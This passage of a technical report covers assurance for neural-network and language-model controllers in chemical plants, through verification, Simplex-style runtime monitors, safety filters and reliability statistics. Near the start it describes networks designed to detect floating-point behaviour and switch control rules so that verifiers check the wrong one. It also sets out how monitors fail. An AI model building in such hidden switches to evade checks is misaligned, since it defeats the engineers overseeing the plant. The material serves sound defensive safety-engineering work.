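For a valve, ordinary rounding is much less serious. Single-precision numbers near 55 are about 0.000004 apart, while the invented network's valve position is 5 percentage points above its limit. Rounding matters more if the network chooses between actions, such as "climb" and "descend", because a tiny error can reverse the choice when two scores are nearly equal. Jia and Rinard warn against relying on an unproved margin, since a network may amplify small errors. They built one that multiplies its result by ten million in its last step.

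Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, designed networks that detect how a computer adds numbers, or with what precision, and change their behaviour to match. A network could, for example, contain the sum with 16,777,216 and use the result to switch the valve between two control rules. A verifier that reasons about real numbers would examine only one of the rules. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable, and they knew of none whose guarantees hold when the order of operations can vary. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call the difference between the verified and the running network the "implementation gap".

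Nobody is likely to build such a switch by accident. The possibility is a reason for a plant owner to be careful with a network from an untrusted supplier, even if it comes with a proof. For a network that the owner's engineers trained themselves, conversion and scaling faults are probably a larger risk.

Some verifiers account for rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT, which came third in VNN-COMP 2026, does this when it runs on an ordinary processor. Szász and colleagues proved that such bounds do not necessarily hold for a program that adds the numbers in a different order. Jia and Rinard therefore want the developers of these verifiers to state which ways of running the network their results cover.

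Another remedy is to choose arithmetic in which the order of the additions does not matter. Suppose all weights and all values inside the network are multiples of 1/128. Every exact product, and every sum of products, is then a multiple of 1/16,384, or about 0.00006. If the computer's error is always less than half of that, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value, so the running network agrees exactly with the verified one. However, engineers have to train a network that works with such coarse numbers, and Jia and Rinard note that researchers have studied this much less than training with ordinary numbers.

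Engineers can also verify the program that will run. They could write the network as a plain C program with a fixed order of operations, analyse it with the tools for ordinary code, and compile it with a formally verified compiler such as CompCert. This is slow for large networks. Some solvers model floating-point arithmetic exactly, but according to Jia and Rinard, network verifiers use inexact arithmetic for speed. A plant controller suits this approach better than an image classifier because it can be small and has one second for each decision, so it does not need a graphics processor that reorders the additions.

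### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers can have software faults too, and the competition exposes some of them. In VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an early version of a new tool, gave 955 such answers, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58, alpha-beta-CROWN one, and Vibecheck, the tool written by an AI, none.

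These counts combine false alarms, which waste engineers' time, with false proofs, which can put an unsafe controller into a plant. The organisers find a false proof mainly when another tool produces a counterexample, so the mistake goes unnoticed if no tool finds one. For that reason, the competition includes problems with known answers, such as networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The 58 errors are also relevant to the aircraft proofs because Teuber and colleagues built their tool on nnenum, though on an earlier version than the one in the 2026 competition.

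Deciding whether a tool is wrong can be difficult. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input just outside the permitted range, and both answers would count as right. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy the limits exactly. A tool still gets its points if the network's output misses the condition by no more than 0.0001, but the organisers do not use that result against a tool that claims a proof.

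Verifiers can have the same numerical faults as controllers. Jia and Rinard cite a report that MIPVerify returned NaN for networks with unimportant connections removed. A program that treats any answer other than "unsafe" as a pass would accept such a network.

The usual remedy in formal verification is a certificate, a record of the proof that a much smaller program can check. Counterexamples are already easy to check, because anybody can run the network on the input. For the invented network, a certificate could consist of the line (q + 1)/2 and the inequality u ≥ 50 + 10t + 5q. A checker would confirm that the line is never below ReLU(q) and that the right-hand side of the inequality is never less than 50, and it would not need to repeat the verifier's search. For a large network with many splits, the certificate has to contain the bounds for every case, so it can become very long. A certificate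 about real numbers would also not cover rounding errors.

VNN-COMP did not require certificates in 2026, so users have to trust alpha-beta-CROWN for its 1,982 proofs, except where other tools reached the same answer. Several research groups, including NeuralSAT's developers, have published methods for producing certificates, and Ladner and colleagues list compulsory certificates as a longer-term goal for the competition.

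## What can a runtime monitor with a fallback controller guarantee?

While the plant runs, a runtime monitor checks whether the plant's state or the neural network's next command meets a stated condition, and hands control to a simpler fallback controller if it doesn't. Engineers then need proofs only for the monitor and the fallback, which can both be small. A proof about the network itself holds for one set of weights, so engineers have to repeat at least part of it whenever they retrain the network, but retraining doesn't change the monitor or the fallback.

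### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha described this idea in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity". Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008) explains it with a sorting problem. A programmer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The fast program runs first, and a small piece of proved software lets it rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. A check then goes through the list once to confirm that it is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the items. The result is always correct, even if the fast program is full of bugs.

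This is a recovery block, and it works because it is easy to check that a list is sorted. It is harder to check that a valve position is correct, because at 155 °C openings of 45 and 60 per cent might both be reasonable. Sha's Simplex architecture for control systems therefore uses a weaker test. It allows any command, even a mediocre one, as long as the fallback could still recover the plant afterwards.

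*Certified Control* (2021), a paper on autonomous vehicles, explains when the monitor should switch to the fallback. Engineers first define the safe states of the system. Within these they find the recovery region, the states from which the fallback can always regain control without leaving the safe states. The monitor switches at the boundary of this region. The plant stays safe whatever the network commands, provided that it starts inside the region, the switch happens at the boundary, and the fallback behaves as proved.

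The fallback does not have to perform as well as the network, a difference that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex. At Yokkaichi, a fallback could use more steam than the learned controller and still do its job. Sha's example from aviation is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the 747's control laws, which airlines had used for more than 25 years. The aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the older controller can handle while the newer one is in use. In a chemical plant, the fallback could be a PID loop that has run the reactor for years.

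### When to switch

The monitor has to act while recovery is still possible, which may be well before any safety rule is broken. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has broken no rule because it has not hit the wall, but it can no longer brake in time.

Suppose the invented reactor's fallback opens the cooling valve fully and starts a standby coolant pump. Together these can stop a rise of up to 0.3 °C per second, but only after a delay. The monitor needs 5 seconds to confirm a high temperature and switch, and it takes another 60 seconds before full cooling acts. To be cautious, the engineers count on no cooling at all during these 65 seconds. If the temperature rises by r °C per second, the monitor must switch no later than at

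180 − 65 × r

to keep the reactor from reaching its trip point of 180 °C. With the cooling valve shut, the reactor normally warms by 0.1 °C per second, which gives 180 − 6.5 = 173.5 °C.

Now suppose the network has overcooled the reactor for some time, and the unreacted feed in the vessel begins to react all at once. The temperature rises by 0.3 °C per second. If the monitor still switches at 173.5 °C, the temperature climbs another 19.5 °C to 193 °C. The monitor should have switched at 160.5 °C.

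| Rate of rise | Latest safe switch | Peak if the monitor switches at 173.5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 °C per second | 176.8 °C | 176.8 °C |
| 0.1 °C per second | 173.5 °C | 180 °C |
| 0.2 °C per second | 167 °C | 186.5 °C |
| 0.3 °C per second | 160.5 °C | 193 °C |

The peaks do not account for the SIS, which in the last case would shut the feed about 22 seconds after the temperature passed 173.5 °C. That would not remove the feed already in the vessel, so the reactor could still go well above 180 °C.

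A fixed threshold of 160.5 °C would be early enough for every rate in the table. But the network learned to run the reactor at up to 165 °C, so the monitor would often take over when nothing was wrong. A better monitor would estimate the rate and switch when the temperature plus 65 seconds times the rate reaches 180 °C. At a rise of 0.02 °C per second, the network would then keep control up to 178.7 °C.

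The rate is hard to measure. If each reading can be off by 0.05 °C, the difference between two readings a second apart can be off by 0.1 °C, enough to shift the switching temperature by 6.5 °C. Averaging over a longer time removes most of this noise but adds to the 5 seconds.

The rate can also change after the switch. If it rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.3 °C per second during the 65 seconds, it averages 0.2, and a switch at 173.5 °C leads to a peak of 186.5 °C. Engineers therefore need an upper bound on how quickly the reaction can speed up, which they can get only from knowledge of the chemistry.

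Sometimes no threshold is low enough for the fallback to stop the reactor from overheating. In the reactor model from the network proofs, a half-open valve removes as much heat as the reaction normally gives off, so a fully open valve removes twice as much, offsetting 0.2 °C of warming per second. If the reaction warmed the reactor by 0.3 °C per second, the temperature would still rise by 0.1 °C per second with the valve fully open and no standby pump. The recovery region would contain no state with a reaction this fast, and the fallback would need a different action, such as injecting a substance that stops the reaction.

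For a plant with one important temperature, engineers can work out the recovery region on paper, but this quickly becomes impractical with many variables. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which the monitor simulates the fallback from the plant's present state in every cycle. If the simulated plant stays within its limits and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe, the network may stay in control. The computation is manageable because it follows only one manoeuvre. However, the prediction becomes more sensitive to noise and model errors as the manoeuvre gets longer.

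Checking at run time can replace an advance proof that the fallback is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which the fallback may be a neural network. The system accepts a fallback plan only after checking that it is safe from the state in which it would start, and the last approved plan remains available until a new one passes. The researchers proved the architecture safe and used it to prevent collisions in simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands.

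### Correcting single commands

Handing over the whole plant is a drastic response to one bad command. A safety filter changes only the command, and as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter allows only commands for which h falls slowly enough never to reach the edge:

dh/dt ≥ −γ × h

The constant γ determines how quickly the plant may approach the edge. For the invented reactor, let h be 170 °C minus the temperature T, and let γ be 0.01 per second. With the earlier formula for how the temperature changes when the valve is u per cent open, the condition becomes

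0.1 × (1 − u/50) ≤ 0.01 × (170 − T)

At 160 °C this permits any valve position. At 165 °C the valve must be at least 25 per cent open, at 169 °C at least 45 per cent and at 170 °C at least 50 per cent. If the network proposes 10 per cent at 165 °C, the filter sends 25 per cent to the valve. If it proposes 60 per cent, the filter passes that value on unchanged. The network keeps control throughout, and the valve does not jump between two controllers.

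However, the formula assumes that cooling acts immediately. If cooling takes a minute to act, opening the valve at 169 °C is too late, and the engineers' description of the plant's state would have to include cooling that has been commanded but has not yet taken effect. Hobbs and colleagues note that these filters generally need more computing power than a simple switch.

Researchers in reinforcement learning often call such a filter a shield, especially if it also runs during training. If the network chooses valve positions in steps of 10 per cent, a shield with the same rule would remove the 0, 10 and 20 per cent positions from its choices at 165 °C. The network can then explore without driving the plant into states it should avoid.

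### Does the plant still match the model?

The recovery region, the filter and the fallback's proof all depend on a model of the plant. Hobbs and colleagues state that the guarantees no longer hold when the real system deviates significantly from the model. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, checks for such deviations while the plant runs.

ModelPlex takes a model of the controller and plant that engineers have proved safe and derives a condition relating one set of measurements to the next, along with a proof that the condition is correct. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), the resulting monitor sits between the controller and the actuator and can veto a command in favour of a safe fallback. It resembles a Simplex monitor in this respect, but it also checks whether the plant has behaved as the model allows.

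In the earlier example of deposits in the cooling jacket, the reactor warms by 0.001 °C per second while the model predicts that it cools by 0.01 °C per second. After one second the real and predicted temperatures differ by 0.011 °C, too little for an ordinary plant thermometer to show. After a minute they differ by 0.66 °C, and the monitor can report that the model no longer fits the reactor.

*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), which extends the method to plants with incomplete measurements, explains why some violations are easier to recover from than others. The monitor can discard a bad command before it reaches the valve, but it can detect a departure from the model only through its physical effects, after the departure has begun. The fallback can recover if it acts at the start of the violation, but this conclusion relies on the model, which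 no longer describes the plant. At that point a plant operator would be wise to respond with a large margin, for example by reducing the feed.

### How a monitor fails

A monitor that reads the same thermometer as the network will fail along with it if the reading freezes. Separate sensors are not always enough. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes how an Airbus A340 lost two engines over Europe in February 2005 because the tanks supplying them had run empty, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. Two computers controlled the movement of fuel between tanks, and the one that the system rated healthier could not send its commands. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could raise a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

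Shared code and shared computers cause similar problems. Sha says engineers have to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works correctly despite all the faults they have assumed. If the reactor's monitor runs in the same process as the network, an unhandled exception stops both, and an endless loop in the network's code keeps the monitor from running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects the plant only from faults in the complex controller. A fault in the operating system could disable the fallback as well. Extra functions inside the protective software are also a risk, as Turkey Point's self-test showed.

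Even a small condition can contain a programming mistake. The test "T + 65 × r > 180" misses a NaN, as the alarm test "T > 180" did, so the monitor should first check that T and r are finite.

A monitor that was correct when installed can start switching too late. If wear lengthens the standby pump's start-up from 60 to 90 seconds, the latest safe switching temperature falls from 173.5 to 170.5 °C when the temperature is rising at 0.1 °C per second. A monitor that still switches at 173.5 °C lets the temperature reach 183 °C. The software has not changed, so only a test of the pump would reveal the fault.

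The fallback may also fail because it has rarely been in control. Suppose a PID loop with a setpoint of 150 °C runs in the background while the network holds the reactor at 152 °C. After an hour, the loop's integral term has accumulated 2 °C × 3,600 s = 7,200 °C·s. With an integral gain of 0.01, that alone would open the cooling valve by 72 percentage points. When the loop takes over, it opens the valve much too far, the reactor cools, and unreacted feed builds up. Engineers usually prevent this by making the idle loop follow the actual valve position, but if somebody forgets that setting, only a real handover will reveal the mistake. A monthly handover during calm operation would find it with little disruption.

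False alarms can make people remove the protection. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system on F-16 fighters that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The pilot is the "complex controller" in this system. In May 2016 it saved a student who had lost consciousness in a turn, after the aircraft had fallen from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. During development, one pilot said that pilots would probably switch the system off after a single unnecessary pull-up. The designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They measured how late pilots would pull up and set the system to act only with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

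There is no reason to copy that order of priorities in a process plant, because its operators can tolerate an unnecessary switch to a PID loop much better than a pilot can tolerate a sudden manoeuvre. However, if the monitor returns control to the network as soon as the temperature falls below the threshold, and the network repeats its mistake, control will switch back and forth between the network and the fallback. A latched monitor keeps the fallback in control until a further condition is met, such as an operator having looked at the problem.

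False alarms can also be dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby report that on an American Airlines flight in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the main instruments while the pilots were trying to regain control. The monitor worked as specified, but the specification did not distinguish a broken data link from a real emergency. Similarly, a reactor rule that rejects any temperature rise above 0.2 °C per second as a sensor fault would discard correct readings in the most dangerous situation, when the temperature really is rising that fast.

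### Putting a number on it

The monitor may contain a fault, so engineers still need to estimate how often the whole system will fail. Experiments with independently written programs showed that they cannot do this by multiplying the failure rates of two programs, because a case that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid this problem when one channel is complex and the other is so simple that it may have no dangerous faults.

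Their work began with the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, which has two separate systems that can shut down the reactor. The main one contains about 100,000 lines of code, and regulators required it to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The other is hard-wired, does much less and shuts down the reactor without software. Nobody could credibly call the main system free of faults, but it was reasonable to think that the simple one might be.

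Let A be the complex channel and B the simple one. Let P_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and P_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. The plant is unprotected only if both channels fail on the same demand, and B can fail only if it is imperfect, so the probability that the plant is unprotected is at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect is a property of the whole program and does not make the present demand any harder for A. For given values of P_A and P_B, the probability that the plant is unprotected is therefore at most P_A × P_B.

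That leaves the causes that would defeat both channels, such as a wrong safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for these, so the probability that the system fails on a demand is at most

C + P_A × P_B

Their example uses 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for P_A and 1 in 100 for P_B. P_A times P_B is 1 in 100,000, and adding C gives about 2 in 100,000, or one failure in 50,000 demands. If much more analysis reduced P_B to 1 in 10,000, the total would fall only to about 1 in 99,000, because C stays the same. British nuclear assessors do not accept claims for common causes below 1 in 100,000, so further proofs about the simple channel soon improve the result very little.

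The bound is cautious in one way, since it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. It also assumes that each channel can put the plant in a safe state on its own, and that the tests behind P_A match the demands that occur in operation. If anyone finds a single failure of B, the claim that B may be perfect no longer holds, and B has to be replaced. The formula leaves out hardware failures, although Littlewood and Rushby say that engineers can easily add them.

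The hardest assumption concerns assessors' judgement, on which P_A and P_B partly depend. A failure of A may make an assessor doubt whether the designers of B understood the plant either. Littlewood and Rushby put all such doubts into C. They also mention a method based on degrees of confidence. If assessors are 95 per cent sure that A fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, and 90 per cent sure that the chance of B being imperfect is below 1 in 10,000, they can be 85 per cent sure that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 100 million. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later addressed the same difficulty for a "quasi-perfect" second channel in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

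A controller works continuously, whereas a shutdown system acts only on demand, so Littlewood and Rushby use rates for a complex controller with a simple monitor. The rate of undetected dangerous failures is at most M + F × P_B, where M is the rate of failures in anything the two share, F is the controller's rate of dangerous failures, and P_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. If the reactor's network makes a dangerous mistake once a year, the chance that the monitor is imperfect is 1 in 100, and a shared thermometer gives both a wrong reading once in 100 years, the bound is 0.01 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.02 a year, or once in 50 years.

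A monitor ten times more trustworthy would lower the bound to 0.011, and so would a separate thermometer that made shared failures ten times rarer. Doing both would lower it to 0.002, or once in 500 years. The bound covers only detection, so engineers have to add the chance that the fallback fails. The SIS provides another layer of protection.

### Language models as plant supervisors

A language model is too slow and unpredictable to set a valve every second, but it could take over some of the operators' work when a plant leaves its normal range. The design researchers have settled on partly resembles Simplex. The model may only propose an action from a fixed list, and conventional software checks the proposal before it takes effect.

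*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of check. A symbolic check confirms, for example, that the named valve exists and that the plant may move from its present operating mode to the proposed one. It takes almost no time, but it would approve a temperature setpoint that the cooling system cannot reach. A simulation of the plant catches that mistake but takes longer. If the software rejects a proposal, the language model receives the reason and tries again. After a fixed number of attempts, an engineered fallback takes over. The tutorial advises against using a language model if a simple set of rules already covers the problem, or if the plant needs a reaction within milliseconds.

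In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested the design on a simulated installation of four tanks with pumps and valves, using leaks, blockages, and pump and sensor faults. They used two small OpenAI models, already old by 2026. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 51. The weaker model never left out a device it needed, but it added some it should not have used. When the main pump was degraded, it switched that pump on anyway and succeeded in only five of ten runs. Telling it what was wrong corrected fewer than half of the runs that needed correction. The two models took 33 and 41 seconds on average to complete a run. In 33 seconds, the invented reactor warms by 3.3 °C at its normal rate without cooling, and by almost 10 °C at three times that rate.

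Khalid Alhazmi of the Saudi chemical company SABIC ran a much harder test in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026). He used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation based on a real chemical process that control researchers have used since the 1990s. The simulated plant has a reactor, several other vessels, 41 measurements, and 12 valves and other devices to adjust. It shuts down if the reactor exceeds 3,000 kilopascals or 175 °C, or if one of three vessels becomes too full or too empty.

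Conventional control loops ran the plant, and the language model supervised them. An alarm or a routine check every two hours called the model, up to 12 times in 48 simulated hours. The model received a summary of the measurements and could test ideas on a simulator. It could then propose changing a setpoint within limits, switching on one of two ready-made protective functions, starting one of four prepared procedures, doing nothing, or shutting the plant down. It could not move a valve directly. A program checked each proposal against fixed limits and, for setpoint changes and protective functions, also simulated the next six hours. Approved actions took effect after three minutes.

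Alhazmi designed 13 scenarios and ran each with three patterns of measurement noise, for a total of 39 episodes. In five scenarios, the basic control loops could cope without help. In another five, a disturbance drove the plant to a trip, and in the remaining three, the plant had to change its product more than the loops could manage. An episode counted as a success if the plant neither tripped nor shut down.

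| Control of the plant | Trips in 39 episodes | Model cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Basic control loops | 15 | None |
| Basic loops with both protective functions on | 0 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort (main model) | 0 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 1 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | $0.07 |

The language models controlled 156 episodes, three of which ended in a trip. In one, Claude at low effort misdiagnosed a change in feed composition as a sticking valve. At high effort, the same model found the right cause in the same episode and kept the plant running. GLM-5.2 was in control during the other two trips. In one, it reacted to a disturbance that would have passed on its own, and its changes drained one of the vessels. In the other, it found the right cause but then changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed that had not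 occurred, and its corrections overfilled the same vessel.

Both GLM-5.2 trips developed through a series of individually acceptable actions. The checking program simulated one action at a time, over at most six hours, without the disturbance that was upsetting the plant (itself a simulation). A Simplex monitor would be less vulnerable to such a series because it checks the plant's state in every cycle, however the plant reached it, but it would still need a model that allows for the disturbance. The Tennessee Eastman design also lacks the proved fallback controller that Simplex uses. If the program rejects an action, the plant stays under its basic control loops, and with those it tripped in all 15 episodes of the scenarios that needed help.

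To find out how much the checks contributed, Alhazmi ran the main model again without the simulation and then without any checks. The plant stayed within its limits in all 39 episodes both times. In the original runs, the simulation had never rejected an action, and the fixed limits had rejected three, each at the limit or just beyond it. Alhazmi concludes that the good decisions were the model's own and that the checks are an independent layer of protection. The first conclusion follows for this model and these scenarios, but the experiment gives little evidence of how well the checks protect the plant, because they had almost nothing to stop. The checks rejected 27 proposals from GLM-5.2, but Alhazmi did not run that model without them.

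He also argues that the results contradict the view that language models are too erratic to supervise a safety-critical plant, and show a model managing abnormal situations "without a human in the loop". His own comparisons make the achievement look smaller. The basic loops tripped so often because he had switched off two protective functions from the plant's published control strategy. With both on, conventional control had no trips, and a simple table of rules that switched them on in response to alarms did as well as the language model. The model was much better at finding the cause, which it named at some point in all 15 episodes with dangerous disturbances, while the rules did so in only two. That would help the staff who have to repair the plant. The models also often acted unnecessarily, intervening in 42 of the 60 episodes that the basic loops could handle alone and causing one trip.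 During the dangerous disturbances, the main model fed the reactor about 19 per cent less than the conventional strategy did, which reduced production.

Alhazmi's simulation left out much of this report's subject. It included no sensor or valve faults, and the plant's shutdown system used the true state of the process instead of measurements. The three-minute delay was fixed, so a slow or unavailable model service could not affect the plant. In the hypothetical reactor, three minutes without cooling would raise the temperature by 18 °C. Alhazmi states that nobody has measured how well such results carry over from simulation to a real plant. He does not compare the models with human operators or claim a safety integrity level. He would keep the safety instrumented system in place, with the language model acting below it. A harder test would include a frozen thermometer and a disturbance that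 no protective function was designed to handle.

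## How much assurance can testing and operating experience give, and what do standards accept?

Engineers who pair a network with a monitor need to know how often the network fails, and the direct way to find out is to run it and count the failures. A good network may not fail at all during the test, and the engineers then have to work out how high its true failure rate could still be.

### What a clean run shows

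Suppose a controller fails at random moments, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). The higher the rate, the luckier such a run would be, so engineers look for the rate at which the luck would have a probability of only 5 per cent:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, which gives λ = ln 20 / t ≈ 3/t

This is the 95 per cent upper bound. A controller with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing the test.

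The 35-day trial at Yokkaichi lasted 840 hours, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/840, or 3.6 failures in 1,000 hours, which is about one every 12 days. The real controller is probably much better than this, but the trial is too short to demonstrate that. A year without failures would lower the bound to 3.4 in 10,000 per hour, or three failures a year. To demonstrate a rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour, the controller would have to run without failure for 300,000 hours, about 34 years. If it failed once in that time, the bound would rise to about 4.7/t, where t is the operating time in hours, and the controller would need 54 years in total.

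For a system that acts only on demand, such as the SIS, the same reasoning applies to demands instead of hours. Showing that it fails on at most one demand in 100 takes about 300 demands without a failure. If each simulated demand takes ten minutes, that is 50 hours of testing. Testing can therefore give much more assurance about a trip system than about a controller that runs all the time.

### A million years of testing

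Aviation set much stricter targets. In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to confirm one of them by testing, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A failure probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight corresponds to an average of ten billion hours between failures. Observing a single failure would take, on average, about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

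Correcting faults during testing does not make the testing short enough to be practical. Engineers can extrapolate from how the failure rate falls with each correction, as Butler and Finelli did with data from six experimental programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. On that trend the program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

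*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues, because faults that cause frequent failures show up early and the remaining ones seldom show up. In tests of one military-style command system, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

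Slow systems are an exception if engineers can test them quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month in operation and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, 16 days of testing could show that it meets the aviation target. For a system that receives one input a second, as the invented reactor's controller does, testing at the same speed would take 114,000 years.

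With cheap computing, a thousand simulated reactors, each running 100 times faster than a real one, could complete 300,000 hours of testing in three hours. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that such tests are now feasible, but point out that the doubt shifts to the test equipment and the program that decides whether each answer was right. A mistake in the simulated reactor, for example, would be present in all 300,000 hours.

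### The same plant and the same program

The 3/t rule holds only if future use resembles the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note that a program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that engineers have no method for converting results from one environment to another. If the invented reactor runs for 840 hours at 150 °C without failure and the feed meter never reads zero, the run provides no evidence about the missing check for zero in the division.

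Sometimes it is better to count events than hours. Suppose most of the controller's faults would appear during start-ups, and the reactor starts twice a year. Ten years without a failure would include 20 start-ups, which gives an upper bound of about 14 per cent on the probability of failure per start-up. Counting the same ten years in hours would give a bound of 3.4 in 100,000 per hour, which looks far more reassuring.

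The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. When a pump failed to start at Turkey Point, engineers attributed it to an intermittent fault, and the defective sequencers stayed in service.

The program has to stay the same too. Most methods for predicting reliability assume that a correction removes the fault and changes nothing else. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) call this assumption unacceptable for safety-critical work, because a bad correction can do unlimited harm. The only direct way to gain confidence in the corrected program is to run it for a long time again. A British study group on computers in nuclear plants similarly concluded that changes to software have much less predictable results than changes to mechanical equipment, because small software changes can have large effects (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998, *The use of computers in safety-critical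 applications*).

Retraining can change every weight in a network, so operating evidence for one version does not automatically apply to the next. If the reactor's owner retrains the network each month, no version runs for more than about 730 hours, and the bound on its failure rate never falls below 4 in 1,000 per hour, however many years the plant operates. To use evidence from earlier versions, engineers would need to show separately that the new one is no worse, for example by proving the same properties again and replaying recorded upsets. Retraining the network does not reset the operating evidence for the monitor and the fallback.

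Makers of ordinary instruments, such as pressure transmitters, can gather evidence faster by pooling operating hours from many copies. Lundteigen (2026), in the university text *Functional Safety*, cites a suggestion by the certification company Exida that a device needs 30 million hours of use across at least ten applications. A thousand devices reach that in 3.4 years, provided customers report failures properly. Lundteigen adds that a hardware or software upgrade can invalidate the data. A network trained for one distillation column has no other copies, so its developers cannot pool hours in this way.

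### Adding other evidence

Engineers judge a controller by its test hours and also by who wrote it, how it was checked and how earlier versions behaved. Bayesian statistics can combine these kinds of evidence by using the background knowledge to form an initial belief about the failure rate, then updating that belief with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) begin with an observer who knows nothing. After t₀ clean hours, this observer gives the program a probability of

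t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours without failure. After 840 clean hours, the chance of another 840 is 50 per cent, and the chance of a clean year is 840 / 9,600, or about 9 per cent.

Now suppose that the engineers' earlier experience counts as 10,000 clean hours. Before any test, they would give the controller a 53 per cent chance of a clean year. After 840 clean hours, the figure is 55 per cent. The trial has added only two percentage points, so nearly all of the confidence was there at the start. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that anyone who tests a program for 1,000 hours and concludes that it will probably run for a million must have believed that before the test.

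Such a belief needs its own justification, and a good record on earlier projects provides less of it than one might expect. If a team's last ten programs all met their targets, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will is 11/12. A one-in-twelve chance of missing the target is large when the target is one failure in a million hours. A proof is stronger evidence, but it applies to a model of the program and its surroundings. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that combining these sources of evidence helps, though not dramatically.

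In 2011 they put more weight on the probability that a program has no fault at all, which the two-channel bound also needs for the simple channel. If engineers are 99 per cent sure that a program contains no dangerous fault, the chance that it ever fails dangerously is at most 1 per cent, whether it runs for a day or for 30 years. A program with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour has a 93 per cent chance of failing at least once in 30 years. Proofs and simple designs give evidence about whether a program is free of faults, while hours of testing mostly give evidence about its failure rate.

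They also corrected a common misreading of their earlier paper, which people had cited as proof that nobody can claim fewer than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had set no such limit, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and a nuclear trip program of a few lines should not have the same limit as a national air traffic control system. They were disappointed that after 20 years nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

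### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 divides safety functions into four levels. It rates a function that acts less than once a year on average by its probability of failing when needed, and one that acts more often or continuously by its rate of dangerous failures per hour. The last two columns of the table apply the rule of three to the less strict end of each level's band.

| Level | Failures on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean demands needed | Clean running needed |
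|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 300 | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 3,000 | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 30,000 | 34,000 years |

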